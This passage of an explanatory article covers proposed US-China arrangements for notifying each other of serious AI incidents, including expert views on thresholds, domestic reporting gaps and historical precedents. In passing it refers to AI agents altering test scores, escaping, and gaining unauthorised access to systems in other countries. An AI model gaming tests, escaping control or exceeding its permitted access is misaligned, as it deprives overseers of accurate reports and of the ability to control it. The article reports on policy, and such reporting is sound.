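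Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Neither threshold would cover the altered test scores. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, included unexpected behaviour during AI research, which would cover them. A threshold based on harm is easier to agree on, but it would exclude most early signs of misalignment.

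Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large companies to report incidents to them. The United States has no such federal rules, so its government could promise to warn Beijing about an incident and then fail to because an American company had not reported it.

Within five months of Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention requiring states to notify others of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders, though it took a disaster to prompt them. But having a communication channel does not guarantee a response. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

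Sharing technical details is even harder. After a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed in 1996, the satellite's manufacturer, Loral, helped review the failure. It later paid $20 million to settle charges that it had given China technical information without a licence. An AI company that explained to Chinese developers how its agents had escaped could face similar legal trouble, because the explanation might also help those developers build more capable agents.

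Bessent added on 10 November that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents and expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange would address faults before they caused an incident. Gilad Abiri likewise proposed in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

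Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans must take part in any major military action that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this. In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". This wording is broader and commits nobody to anything specific, and neither account defines an incident.

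Neither says who would answer the line. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, had named who would be at each end as one of the main open questions. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche said this matters because, if an American AI agent entered sensitive Chinese systems, or the reverse, neither government has a clear way to assure the other that it had not ordered an attack.

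The trade dispute could still spoil the arrangement. On 16 November the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures but on 24 November extended its suspension of curbs on critical mineral exports, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

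The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue. Whether they met that day remains unconfirmed.
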